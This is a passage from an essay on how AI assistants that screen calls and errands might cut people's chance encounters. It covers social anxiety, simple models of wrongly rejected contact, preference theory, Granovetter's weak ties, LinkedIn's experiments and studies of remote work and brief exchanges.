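Participants in these experiments were free to start, steer and leave their conversations. Harassment is different because the other person starts it and may not let it end. Many women choose seats and routes with harassment in mind, and the London data may reflect this caution. Women made up 59% of the passengers participants talked to, but only 29% of the participants who failed to talk to anyone had been sitting next to a woman. Female participants mostly talked to other women, while men talked to both sexes about equally.

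A person can be too pessimistic about the typical stranger and still be right to avoid strangers. Suppose nineteen out of twenty conversations each improve a woman's life by one point, but after the twentieth a man follows her home, which makes her life worse by thirty points. Overall, she is eleven points worse off, although 95% of the conversations were pleasant. An experiment in which a few hundred volunteers each have one conversation on a busy train is very unlikely to include a conversation like the twentieth, so it cannot show that her caution is a mistake.

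Discrimination also gives some people better grounds for pessimism than others. A man whom letting agents have brushed off because of his accent knows something about his own prospects that a study's average does not reflect. If an assistant makes the first enquiry for him, he misses a phone call and may avoid an insult. The mothers who took their parenting questions to chatbots after feeling judged in online groups were also relying on past experience, whereas the quiet taxi passengers in Chicago had few earlier conversations to judge by.

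The studies of old friends deliberately left out draining relationships. Aknin and Sandstrom asked participants to choose someone they would be happy to hear from, and in their later experiments they excluded friendships that had ended in a falling-out. Their results are therefore not a reason to write to a former friend who belittled people or only ever rang to borrow money. Someone judging a person they have known for years also knows far more about them than a commuter knows about a stranger.

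Disability can affect how much effort a conversation takes as well as how enjoyable it is. A passenter who lip-reads has to concentrate hard to follow a stranger on a noisy train. Someone with chronic fatigue may have the energy for only one conversation that day and want to save it for a daughter. Either might enjoy talking to a seatmate but be worse off by the evening, and a rating given at the end of the journey would not measure that later effect.

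Solitude also has value of its own. The Londoners who sat alone rated their journey slightly better than normal, and the ratings may have understated the benefit because they covered happiness, sadness and pleasantness but not calm, which is much of what people want from being alone. In Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), people who read about the benefits of solitude before spending time by themselves had a larger increase in calm, contented feelings than a comparison group.

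### Social anxiety

Avoidance brings relief to people with social anxiety. Social anxiety disorder, an intense and lasting fear of being judged or humiliated by others, can make calling a dentist feel unbearable. If an assistant makes the call, the dread stops at once. The patient also gets an appointment, which some anxious people would otherwise put off until they needed a tooth pulled.

The immediate relief of avoiding a call also helps keep the fear going, because it makes the person more likely to avoid the next one. They don't find out that the receptionist would have been kind, or that an awkward pause would have passed. Clinicians see the same problem with subtler precautions, such as rehearsing every sentence, because patients credit the precaution when a conversation goes well.

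Cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard psychological treatment, works against this. Patients enter feared situations in manageable steps, predict what will happen, and compare the prediction with the outcome. In controlled trials they improve more than patients on a waiting list. The treatment usually includes other elements, so the trials do not isolate the harm done by avoidance, but they show that people can learn to fear such situations less. Sandstrom and colleagues' scavenger hunt works in a similar way, although its players were not patients.

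The same phone call can therefore be worth delegating for one person and worth making for another. Someone in pain who has put off the dentist for a year should probably let the assistant make the call. Someone in therapy who is working up to phone calls might ask the assistant to help prepare what to say, then make the call themselves.

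## What a filter does with mistaken judgments

A passenger who expects little from a conversation can still change their mind when the person in the next seat smiles. A filter applies the same low expectation every time, before the passenger has seen anyone. A simple model shows when this does harm and how much.

### Wrong admissions and wrong rejections

Suppose every possible encounter has a true value, meaning everything it would turn out to be worth to the user, including later benefits and harms. The filter predicts this value from the user's instructions and habits, and admits an encounter only if the predicted value outweighs the time and effort involved.

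| | True value above the cost | True value below the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Admitted** | A welcome chat goes ahead | **Wrong admission:** the user has to listen to a sales pitch |
| **Rejected** | **Wrong rejection:** the user never meets a neighbour they would have liked | The sales pitch never reaches the user |

When a filter lets through someone it should have blocked, such as a salesman, the user notices and can make the filter stricter. But users don't know about contact that was wrongly blocked, and the assistant has no outcome to compare with its prediction. Nearly all complaints will therefore be about letting too much through, and a developer who goes by complaints will keep tightening the filter.

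People have the same trouble without software. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005) explains that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because people tend to avoid those who made a bad impression, and so collect no further evidence. Suppose a cashier is friendly (+1) on half of all days and curt (-1) on the other half. Customers who meet the cashier on a friendly day come back once, and the rest go to another shop. A quarter of the customers then have an average impression of +1, a quarter have one of 0, and half stay at -1. The mean impression is -0.25, although the cashier's true average is 0 and no customer misjudged a visit. People who keep meeting without choosing to, such as next-door neighbours, are more likely to revise a bad first impression, and a filter can remove those meetings.

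In *Undersociality*, Epley, Kardas and colleagues use the term "asymmetric learning" because people get feedback when they approach others but not when they avoid them. In one set of experiments they review, introverts expected to enjoy acting bold and talkative less than extraverts did, but both groups enjoyed it more than acting reserved. In the scavenger hunt described earlier, players who only observed strangers were as pessimistic after a week as before it. Epley and colleagues suggest that such pessimism can create a market for products. A tourist who expects strangers to refuse to take a photograph may buy a selfie stick, and then has no reason to ask them and learn whether they would agree.

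The harm depends heavily on the size of the mistake. Suppose the true net values of possible encounters are spread evenly from -5 to +5, and a filter underrates every encounter by half a point. It wrongly rejects 5% of them, all barely worth having, for an average loss of about 0.01 points per possible encounter. If it underrates them by 2.5 points, it wrongly rejects 25%, and the average loss is about 0.31 points. An error five times as large does 25 times the harm because it excludes more encounters, including better ones. By this measure, the London commuters' slight error would hardly matter, but the financial executives' error, about a quarter of the scale, would.

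This calculation assumes that the filter scores each encounter separately. A rule such as "no unknown callers" gives every unknown caller the same score, so it rejects the best along with the worst.

### Ten chats a week

Suppose a user could have ten short chats with strangers every week and expects each to have a net value of -1 point. Each is actually worth +0.5, and one in 1,000 also leads to something worth a further 500, such as a much better job or a happy marriage. Spread over 1,000 chats, that adds 0.5 to the average, bringing it to +1. The filter rejects all ten chats. According to its estimate, this makes the user 10 points better off each week, but it actually makes them 10 points worse off.

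Half of that loss comes from missing large gains, which are rare. At ten chats a week, a user who talked to everyone would have one about once every two years, and 59% of such users would go a whole year without one.

| Assumptions | True value of the average chat | Weekly effect of rejecting ten chats |
|---|---|---|
| As above | +1 | Loses 10 |
| No rare gain | +0.5 | Loses 5 |
| Ordinary chat worth -0.5, with the rare gain | 0 | None |
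| Ordinary chat worth -0.5, no rare gain | -0.5 | Saves 5 |
| As above, but one chat in 1,000 also does harm worth -500 | +0.5 | Loses 5 |

If ordinary chats are mildly pleasant, rejecting them is a mistake even without rare large gains, though a smaller one. If they are mildly unpleasant, filtering them out helps the user unless they occasionally lead to a large gain. A rare disaster counts just as much in favour of filtering.

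The experiments on commuters and students give some support to the figure for ordinary chats, but almost no evidence about the rare gain. If one conversation in 1,000 led to such a gain and 400 volunteers each had one conversation, there would be a 67% chance that none of the volunteers would have one. The value of +500 is equally uncertain. It should include only what the user would not have found some other way, and many people who meet a partner on a train would have met someone else later.

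### When many people use filters

In *Social exploration*, Tsang, Barrentine and colleagues compare looking for friends with foraging for food, but note that a potential friend, unlike food, can refuse. Because a conversation needs two willing people, when one person's filter screens it out, the other person loses it too, even if they don't use a filter.

Suppose half the people in a town use filters, and each filter removes 40% of its user's possible encounters. Before the filters, everyone met future users and non-users equally often.

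| Who meets | Share of meetings before | How many survive | Share of the original total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two users | 25% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 9% |
| A user and a non-user | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Two non-users | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| **All** | **100%** | | **64%** |

Half of a user's meetings were with other users, and 36% of those remain. The other half were with non-users, and 60% of those remain. Users therefore keep 48% of their meetings. The filter they chose removes 40%, and other users' filters remove another 12%. Non-users lose 20% of their meetings without having chosen a filter. If everyone in the town used a filter, only 36% of meetings would remain.

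The calculation assumes that two users' filters decide independently, which isn't true when the filters work from similar information. For example, two assistants might both steer their users away from the supermarket at its busiest hour, and so remove the same meeting. If the filters of two users always agreed, pairs of users would keep 60% of their meetings, and the town as a whole would keep 70%. If the filters never rejected the same meeting, pairs of users would keep only 20%, and the town 60%. Non-users keep 80% in both cases.

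Non-users would lose fewer chance meetings if they rarely mixed with users, and none if users met only other users. People can also make up for lost meetings. Someone who finds nobody free to talk at the bus stop can ring a friend, so a 20% loss of chance meetings need not mean a 20% loss of company.

Non-users could also lose more than a fifth. If a man invites his neighbours to coffee and their assistants decline twice, he may conclude that the neighbours dislike him and stop inviting anyone. Nobody has tested whether people take an assistant's refusal this personally.

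### Which preferences to follow

An assistant can follow stated preferences, informed preferences, or what past choices suggest the user wants, which economists call revealed preferences. These can differ widely, as they did for the London commuters, who expected to enjoy talking but rarely did it. An assistant that followed their forecasts would seat them next to someone chatty, while one that followed their past choices would look for an empty carriage.

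*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how users' habits can mislead even a company that wants only to make them happy. In its example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

In their mathematical model, a user of a media platform has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each item, the forward-looking side wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, the user still goes on for as long as items appeal to the impulsive side, which each does with probability *p*. An item is worth *v* on average while the forward-looking side is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is worth *W*. For a user who visits the platform, this gives:

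- Expected number of items: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Expected benefit: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, the user watches five items and gains 5 points if nothing appeals to impulse (*p* = 0). At *p* = 0.5 the user watches six and gains 4, and at *p* = 0.8 the user watches nine and gains only 1. Once *p* passes about 0.83, a visit does more harm than good, and the user quits. Until then, the platform records longer visits as *p* rises, just as it would if the videos were getting better.

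People eat more chips and watch more videos than they want to, but they may talk to strangers less than they want to. In both cases, an assistant can't reliably infer what they want from what they do. If a user hands over every phone call, the assistant can't tell from the record whether the user is better off or has merely given in to a moment's reluctance each time. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the wishes of a person's forward-looking side as the person's real preferences, but that helps less with conversations. The Chicago commuters had thought calmly about talking and wrongly predicted that it would be unpleasant, so more self-control would not have corrected them.

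Better information might have corrected the mistaken judgment, which is the argument for following informed preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) regard this as a partial solution. They accept that a single score for what the user prefers can work for a narrow task such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people know how they weigh price against quality. But such a score usually leaves out the people the user would have met on the way, so an errand can get full marks even when the user loses that contact.

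Informed preferences also give no clear answer when people change for reasons other than learning. Someone who has lived with a strict filter for five years may have grown used to a quiet life and sincerely prefer it. More facts would not settle whether the assistant should serve that preference or the more sociable one the person had before. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) object in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers usually treat preferences as stable and independent of the AI, when they are neither. Preferences can also conflict on a single day. A user may want no interruptions this afternoon and more friends by next summer, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that it is unclear which preference should take priority.

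Companies train models largely on ratings of what people like at the time. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that such ratings miss slow harms and harms to society. The researchers, who work at Google, want developers to state whose welfare they are optimising, over what period, and who is harmed. A satisfaction rating for a filter would fail on all of these points. Users can't mark the filter down for encounters they never heard about, and people who don't use it can't rate it.

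### Encounters that change what a person values

Some experiences are hard to value in advance even with good information. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like. Paul compares people who have never had a child to Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves the room, she cannot know what seeing red is like or whether she will enjoy it. Having a child may also replace a person's core preferences, so a parent may want different things from what they wanted when they decided.

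Meeting a future spouse could have a similar effect. A woman who loves travelling alone might talk to a stranger on a train, marry that person, and ten years later care more about her family than about any journey. Without the conversation, she might be just as content on her own. Each version of her could know all about the other life and still prefer her own, so the conversation may have no single value. The +500 in the earlier example, which is unmeasured, may therefore also be impossible to determine.

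The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as changing people gradually. A smile, a coffee or a dinner with a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone by itself, but over decades the relationship does. A filter that assesses each step separately could predict the pleasure of a smile quite accurately and still reject it, because most of the smile's value lies in the later steps it makes possible.

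Several philosophers think that Paul exaggerates the difficulty. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that unfamiliar experiences resemble familiar ones closely enough for people to make a reasonable estimate of their value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew proposes using evidence from people who have already been through the change, including how it altered their preferences. An assistant with many users might collect such evidence. But Moss's work on probability suggests that an average is a poor guide for people who can't tell whether they are exceptions. A passenger with a stammer, for example, may not know whether other passengers' average enjoyment is a guide to their own.

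Paul objects that people who rely on others' valuations are not choosing authentically for themselves. This objection matters for the decision to become a parent, but hardly for a ten-minute chat, since nearly everyone has had one.

### Reasons to trust the filter

Even if a user underrates strangers, that doesn't mean an assistant should arrange for the user to meet more of them. A woman who tells it to keep strangers away may know that she would enjoy the conversation and still want to finish her book. She may also be wrong, but adults are entitled to make mistakes about how they spend their evenings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant helps people make informed choices rather than trying to optimise their lives for them. Denton and colleagues write that ideas of well-being differ between cultures, so a developer who overrides users for their own good may be imposing the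 habits of one culture on everyone else.

Respect for users' choices is a convincing reason to obey an explicit instruction, but a weaker one when the loss of contact is a side effect. Someone who asks how long to soak beans isn't making a decision about calling an aunt, so there is no choice on that point to respect. One user's choice also doesn't settle what happens to non-users, although they have no right to a stranger's conversation.

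Another argument for filters is that an assistant might judge encounters better than its user does. One person learns from a few hundred conversations, while a company could in principle learn from millions. An assistant that had learned from the talkative taxi passengers in Chicago would have advised the quiet ones better than they judged for themselves. With predictions that good, a filter could block more salespeople and let through more neighbours, and its users might end up with more contact than before.

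To correct its mistaken judgments, the assistant would need data on how encounters turned out, and it gets none for those it rejects. If the filters of a million users all turn away the same kind of caller, the company that runs them knows no more about those callers than a single user does. It can find out how those calls would have gone only if somebody answers some of them.

### Exploration

Exploration means deliberately trying an uncertain option, partly to learn what it is like, while exploitation means sticking with the best option found so far. Tsang and colleagues take this distinction from foraging research and apply it to friendship. Spending an evening with an old friend might count as exploitation, and spending it with a running club full of strangers might count as exploration.

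Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that weekly chats with a new neighbour would be worth +1 point each, and an 80% chance that they would be worth -1. The first chat has an expected value of -0.6, so a filter that scores only that chat rejects it. But if one chat is enough to tell, the user can continue only if it was good, and each later week adds an expected 0.2 points. The trial breaks even after three more weeks and is worth 9.6 points over a year, though it isn't worthwhile for someone who is moving away next week.

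Tsang and colleagues distinguish directed exploration, such as new parents using an app to meet other parents, from random exploration, such as parents making friends while picking up their children from childcare. Assistants are well suited to directed exploration because users know what they are looking for and can ask for it. Random exploration is often a by-product of errands, so people may lose it when they hand those errands to an assistant.

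According to foraging theory, exploration is most useful when a place is new, when conditions keep changing, and when good options are unevenly spread. Chance meetings are therefore likely to be especially useful to a parent who has just moved to a new town and is looking for a kindergarten. But people tend to stop searching too soon. Tsang and colleagues cite a study in which participants had to pick one option from a series without going back. The best strategy was to look at 37% of the options before settling, but people settled after fewer than 12%. Choosing friends is less restrictive, because a person can keep several and return to old ones. Even so, people who go to a party to network mostly talk to those they already know.

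More exploration is not always better. Talking to strangers is tiring, some of them are unfriendly, and it may take time away from close friends. Tsang and colleagues cite research in which people with too many social ties were as depressed as people with no friends. The researchers expect a few close friends to matter more where people stay put and crises are common, and a wide circle to matter more where people often move.

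Some people also enjoy discovery for its own sake. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, reports that Paul responds to the problem of unknowable experiences by arguing that a person can rationally choose one because they value the discovery, whether the experience turns out good or bad. Such a user might tell an assistant to let a few strangers through.

Such trials can correct a mistaken view of ordinary chats fairly quickly, but they are of little use for judging rare gains. A user who tries 50 conversations will have a good idea of how pleasant they usually are, but has a 95% chance of missing a gain that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. Estimating how often a conversation leads to a job or a marriage requires records from many people over many years.

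## What acquaintances provide and what remote work did to them

LinkedIn, a social network for professionals, has records of whom its members are connected to and where they work, and it has run experiments on millions of members. The experiments tested an old idea in sociology, that people hear about jobs mainly from acquaintances rather than close friends.

### Why news travels through acquaintances

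Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, began by observing that a person's close friends usually know one another. Suppose Anna spends 60% of her time with one close friend, Ben, and 40% with another, Chloe. If she plans her time with each independently, all three will be together 24% of the time, so Ben and Chloe will probably meet. They will probably also get on, because close friends tend to be alike and both resemble Anna. If they disliked each other, she would have to keep them apart, which would strain everyone. Granovetter simplified this tendency into a rule that two close friends of the same person always know each other at least slightly.

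A bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people, and so between their circles. A close friendship can hardly ever be a bridge. If Anna is close to both Ben and Chloe, then under Granovetter's rule Ben and Chloe also know each other, so news can travel from Anna to Ben through Chloe as well as directly. But Anna's former colleague Dev may know nobody else in her circle, in which case everything her friends hear from Dev's circle comes through him. Bridges are therefore almost always weak ties, although many weak ties are not bridges. For example, a neighbour whom all of Anna's friends also know slightly brings them little news.

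Some roundabout route connects almost any two people in a real town, so Granovetter also considered local bridges, which are ties that give news a much shorter path. If Anna tells a rumour only to close friends, and they do the same, many people will hear it twice while other circles never hear it. In a Michigan junior high school, 851 pupils ranked their eight best friends. Chains of first and second choices reached the fewest pupils, and chains of seventh and eighth choices reached the most. In another study, white Americans tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger by passing it through people who knew each other. Half of the chains reached the stranger when the first Black person to receive the booklet from a white participant was an acquaintance, compared with 26% when that person was a friend.

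Granovetter also interviewed professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found their job through a contact, only nine had been seeing that person at least twice a week, while 30 had been seeing them less often but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less. Many of the contacts were old college friends or former colleagues. Chance meetings or mutual friends had often revived these ties, and some people got crucial information from someone they had forgotten about. An unplanned meeting can therefore be useful even when it creates no new relationship.

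These numbers don't show that an acquaintance is more useful than a friend, because people have far more acquaintances. Suppose each of the 54 had ten close friends and 200 acquaintances. The friends supplied nine jobs and the acquaintances 45, so each friend would have been four times as likely as each acquaintance to supply one. Granovetter acknowledges this objection but replies that one might expect close friends to make up for their small number by being keener to help. The interviews could not settle the matter because nobody had counted people's acquaintances. Watts, in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*, points out that this hugely influential paper contains only a handful of statistics. Later studies of contacts and jobs had inconsistent results. Greenberg and Fernandez, in *Strength of Weak Ties*, find that unsurprising, since a job match depends on the choices of several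 people.

Granovetter extended the argument from individuals to neighbourhoods. The Italian residents of Boston's West End had close-knit groups of friends but never formed an organisation to fight the redevelopment that destroyed their neighbourhood. Granovetter suggested that too few ties ran between the groups. People rarely join a campaign because of a leaflet alone, and they trust a leader more readily if someone they know can vouch for him or her. One neighbourhood is weak evidence, and others have attributed the failure to organise to the residents' working-class culture instead. But if Granovetter is right, some of the benefit of two people's acquaintance goes to others who know neither of them, and individual users of an assistant would not take that into account.

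### LinkedIn's experiments

In 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million members to different versions of the algorithm behind People You May Know, the feature that suggests new contacts. Some versions led members to add more people with whom they shared few contacts, and others more people with whom they shared many. The 2019 experiments alone covered more than 16 million members, who made about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. *Weak ties, failed tries, and success* (2022), a commentary in *Science*, describes the analysis as "a causal test for a cornerstone of social science".

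The researchers measured the strength of a tie partly by how much two members' contacts overlapped:

- Strength = *M* / (*D*₁ + *D*₂ − *M* − 2)

Here *M* is the number of contacts the two members share, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the numbers of contacts each has. Subtracting 2 removes the two members from the count. If one member has 100 contacts, the other has 60, and they share ten, the strength is 10/148, or about 7%. The researchers also counted the messages that two members exchanged after connecting.

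The researchers recorded a job move when a member joined a company where a contact had reported working at least a year earlier, provided the two had been connected for at least a year. They counted the move whether or not the contact had helped. Two accountants may work at the same firm because it hires many accountants, and they are also likely to know the same people. This may be why stronger ties seemed to lead to more job moves when the researchers compared existing ties. Random assignment avoided this problem because it influenced which ties members formed, independently of their careers.

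It also reversed the result. The chance of a job move rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, and then fell. A contact from a completely different circle may know only of jobs that the member can't do, while one from the same circle may know of nothing new. When ties were measured by messages instead, those with the fewest messages led to the most job moves, and those with the most messages led to the fewest. Even the most useful kind of connection led to a job move only a few times in a thousand. That is roughly the same order of magnitude as the one-in-1,000 chance invented for the earlier example of ten chats a week, but a lasting connection between two professionals is much more likely to lead to a job than a chat with a stranger.

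The pattern also differed between industries. Weak ties prompted more applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software or allow remote work, while strong ties prompted more in industries with less software and fewer robots. The researchers counted applications because the 2019 experiments were too recent for them to follow later job moves. LinkedIn also has relatively few members in retail and wholesale, so the researchers could learn little from its data about someone who gets a shop job through a cousin.

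The experiments suggest that algorithms need not reduce contact with acquaintances. LinkedIn's algorithm helped create these ties, and the company could increase or decrease the number of weak ones by adjusting it. An AI assistant could also suggest people its user would not have thought of. LinkedIn has a commercial reason to make such suggestions, because a network with more connections is more useful to its members, but a company whose assistant books plumbers gains little if the customer also gets to know a neighbour.

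### Acquaintances and daily mood

Small exchanges might also improve an ordinary day. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers ask people to be more or less sociable. Sandstrom and Dunn (2014), in *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, asked some Starbucks customers to smile at the cashier, make eye contact and have a brief conversation. They asked others to have their money ready and avoid unnecessary talk. The sociable customers were in a better mood afterwards, apparently in part because they felt a greater sense of belonging.

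The two groups had only 29 and 31 people, according to a presentation by Sandstrom. With groups that small, only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more would be statistically significant, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect. It also had no group who bought coffee in their usual way, so some of the difference may have come from the hurried customers feeling worse than usual. Because everyone dealt with a cashier, the experiment can't show what people lose when they order through an app and deal with nobody.

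Günaydın, Öztekin and colleagues (2021) studied even briefer exchanges in *Minimal social interactions with strangers predict greater subjective well-being*. In their experiment with 265 commuters, those who greeted or thanked a shuttle driver, or wished the driver well, felt better at that moment than those who didn't speak to the driver. Their better mood may not matter much by the evening, however.

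An experiment in Sandstrom's thesis, *Social interactions and well-being* (2013), tested whether such moments have a cumulative effect. For ten days, participants deliberately interacted with acquaintances more often than usual. They reported more flourishing, and their loneliness fell somewhat more than that of a comparison group, but there was no broad change in their happiness or sense of belonging. This result is more informative about assistants than the coffee shop result, because an assistant would change how much contact a person has over weeks and months. The experiment suggests that the effect on general happiness is small, at least over ten days.

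Other careful experiments also point to modest benefits. Folk and Dunn looked for experiments on happiness in which the researchers had publicly fixed their analysis in advance, which guards against trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable. Scientific American's *Here’s the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* reports that they found 48 papers, including three studies that supported sociability. In one of these, 147 adults acted either talkative or reserved for a week, and the talkative group again had better moods, though introverts benefited less. Dunn compares the typical effect in such research to a diet on which people lose about four pounds. An earlier review by the same pair found only two convincing studies of social interaction, which Nautilus describes as too few for strong conclusions.

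Studies that follow people's ordinary lives are larger and more numerous, but they cannot establish cause as firmly. *Social Interactions and Well-Being* (Sandstrom and Dunn, 2014) found that students were happier on days when they talked to more classmates than usual. In another part of the research, more than 50 people carried two clickers for six days, pressing one whenever they talked to someone close to them and the other whenever they talked to an acquaintance or stranger (Michigan Public, 2023). They were also happier, and felt they belonged more, on days when they talked more with acquaintances and strangers.

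Comparing people with themselves on different days rules out the possibility that cheerful people just know more people, but a good day might still make people chattier. Aşçıgil, Özer and colleagues (2025), in *When close ties falter, do minimal interactions matter?*, found signs of this in a 21-day diary study. On days when friends and family seemed more attentive than usual, people also had more brief exchanges with others. Once the researchers took that attention into account, the number of brief exchanges no longer predicted happiness.

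In a further, unplanned analysis, they found that on days when friends and family were less attentive than usual, people who had at least one brief exchange were happier than people who had none. Acquaintances and strangers may therefore matter most when closer relationships disappoint. If so, an assistant that removes small exchanges would usually do little harm to a person with a loving family, but more to someone whose partner has stopped listening.

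Large surveys also link brief exchanges with life satisfaction. In *Minimal social interactions and life satisfaction*, Aşçıgil, Günaydın and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,266 adults in Turkey. Those who more often greeted, thanked or talked to acquaintances were more satisfied with their lives. In a separate survey of 60,141 people, mostly in Britain, those who had started more conversations with strangers in the past week were also more satisfied. In *New study highlights the psychological power of minimal social interactions*, Dolan (2023) notes that people may misremember how often they talk to others and that the surveys did not directly measure the quality of close relationships.

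To find out whether the exchanges caused the satisfaction, the researchers used instrumental variables. This method requires something that changes how often people talk to others but doesn't affect their satisfaction in any other way, which is hard to find. A friendly neighbourhood, for example, makes people greet each other more, but it may also be safer or have better parks. The method makes a causal effect more plausible, but it is less conclusive than an experiment.

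The mixture of people someone talks to may matter as well as the number. *Relational diversity in social portfolios predicts well-being* (Collins, Hagerty and colleagues, 2022) analysed four samples totalling more than 50,000 people. Someone who talks to a sister, a colleague, a neighbour and a shopkeeper has more diverse contact than someone who talks to the sister four times. People with more diverse contact reported higher wellbeing, even after accounting for the total amount of contact. This is also a correlation, but if diversity does help, an assistant that left its user with only family and close friends could do some harm even if the user spent as much time with others as before.

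Evidence on the balance between close and weak ties is mixed. *The Strength of Weaker Ties* (Fiori, Huxhold and colleagues, 2019), a study of 802 Americans aged 40 and over across three survey waves, found that the number of weaker ties predicted improvements in mood better than the number of close ties did. But *Quality of Life and Multilevel Contact Network Structures Among Healthy Adults* (Yen, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a study in Taiwan, found that people's quality of life may be lower when weak ties make up a large share of their daily contacts. The two findings are compatible, because someone can gain from having more acquaintances and still be worse off if acquaintances are nearly all they have.

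People seem to underrate acquaintances as well as strangers. Özer, Aşçıgil and colleagues (2026), in *Misjudged moments*, asked people in Turkey to predict how pleasant their conversations would be and then had them keep a diary for 21 days. Conversations with both acquaintances and strangers were more pleasant than people had predicted. However, the size of a person's error was not by itself linked to their happiness, so the misjudgment may not do people much harm in daily life.

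### When people stopped sharing a building

When offices closed in March 2020, people stopped running into colleagues in corridors, although they could still write to or call anyone they liked. An AI assistant has a partly similar effect when it removes the occasion for a conversation that the user could still choose to have.

In *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, Yang, Holtz and colleagues (2022) analysed the emails, calendars, messages and calls of 61,182 Microsoft employees in the United States in the first half of 2020. To separate the effects of remote work from the pandemic's other effects, they compared employees who moved out of the office with those who had already worked from home before the pandemic.

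The researchers estimated that company-wide remote work reduced the share of collaboration time employees spent with people in other parts of the company by about a quarter. Employees also shifted some of their collaboration time from weak ties to strong ones, and they added and dropped fewer contacts. They thus made up for some of the lost contact, but mainly with colleagues they already knew well. Such colleagues are convenient for getting work done, but according to Granovetter's theory they are less likely to bring news from elsewhere.

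The Microsoft data end too early to show whether the weak ties recovered. *The effect of co-location on human communication networks* (Carmody, Mazzarello and colleagues, 2022) followed email between researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for longer. It estimated that, because the campus closed, the network lost more than 4,800 weak ties (ties between distant parts of the network) over 18 months. When researchers returned for part of the week in September 2021, some weak ties came back, especially between people who worked near each other.

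After the closure, people who no longer shared a building were less likely to form new ties. They could email researchers in other departments as easily from home, but this didn't compensate for the lost meetings. Someone they met by the coffee machine would have given them a reason to write the next day. An AI assistant could cause a similar loss if it left users free to contact anyone but removed the occasions when they learn that someone is worth contacting.

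Both studies measured messages and meetings that leave an electronic record. They missed conversations in corridors, which disappeared almost completely, so the loss of casual contact was probably larger than they measured. Neither study followed people outside work, where they might have got to know their neighbours better. In 2020, however, the pandemic had also closed most places where people might have found other company. Someone who works from home today can spend the time saved on commuting with a choir or a football team, but these studies cannot show how many do.

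Later research suggests that hybrid work, in which people divide the week between home and office, does little damage to a business. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reported an experiment with 1,612 employees of a Chinese technology company. Working from home two days a week reduced resignations by a third, and the researchers found no effect on performance grades over the next two years. The employees still shared an office three days a week, which may have been enough to maintain most of their weaker ties. Employees who stay longer also have more time to get to know their colleagues.

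The drop at Microsoft doesn't predict the effect of AI assistants, because remote work removed the shared building and with it nearly all unplanned meetings between colleagues. An employee who asks an assistant about a spreadsheet still passes colleagues on the way to lunch. But an assistant can also remove conversations at home, in shops and between people who have never shared an office.

### From an encounter to a tie

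The benefits of weak ties only partly support the case for unchosen contact, because many weak ties are chosen. LinkedIn members clicked on suggested connections, and someone who joins a chess club wants to meet other players. An assistant that removed every chance encounter would leave such ties intact, and it might help people form more of them.

Many unchosen encounters aren't weak ties in Granovetter's sense. He classed neighbours who merely nod to each other, and people and the vendor who sells them a morning newspaper, as having no tie at all. Later writers use the term more loosely. *Weak ties and the value of social connections for autistic people*, for example, includes people who nod to the same fellow commuter. By that definition a familiar cashier is a weak tie, but the evidence about jobs doesn't apply, because it concerned people who knew each other well enough to pass on information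 about an employer. The experiments with baristas and bus drivers did involve such brief encounters, but they measured only a momentary improvement in mood.

Being with people by choice also feels different from being with them because one has to. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad (2022), in *Choice Matters More with Others*, sent text messages to 155 Israeli students three times a day for ten days. The students reported whether they were alone or with others, whether this was by choice, and how they felt. The averages implied by the researchers' estimates, on scales from 1 to 5, were:

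| Situation | Positive feelings | Negative feelings | Satisfaction with life | Sense of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With others by choice | 2.88 | 1.61 | 3.84 | 3.14 |
| With others, not by choice | 2.40 | 1.82 | 3.75 | 2.80 |
| Alone by choice | 2.51 | 1.79 | 3.71 | 2.74 |
| Alone, not by choice | 2.35 | 1.87 | 3.74 | 2.56 |

Chosen company was clearly the best. For students, unchosen company was about as good as chosen solitude, with slightly fewer positive feelings but slightly more meaning. This is a reason not to simply force people together, but it also suggests that unchosen company is less unpleasant than people imagine. Uziel and Schmidt-Barad asked 85 other adults to imagine the same situations at home, and these adults rated unchosen company at 3.05 out of 7 and chosen solitude at 5.58. But the scenario for unchosen company included not wanting to be with those people, which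 may explain much of the difference.

The study's categories don't match chance encounters exactly. Students who were with others "not by choice" were there because of outside demands, so many were probably in lectures or at work. A student who chose to go to a market and ran into a neighbour might have reported being with others by choice. The study also didn't record what the students were doing, so some of the bad mood may have come from the activity rather than the company.

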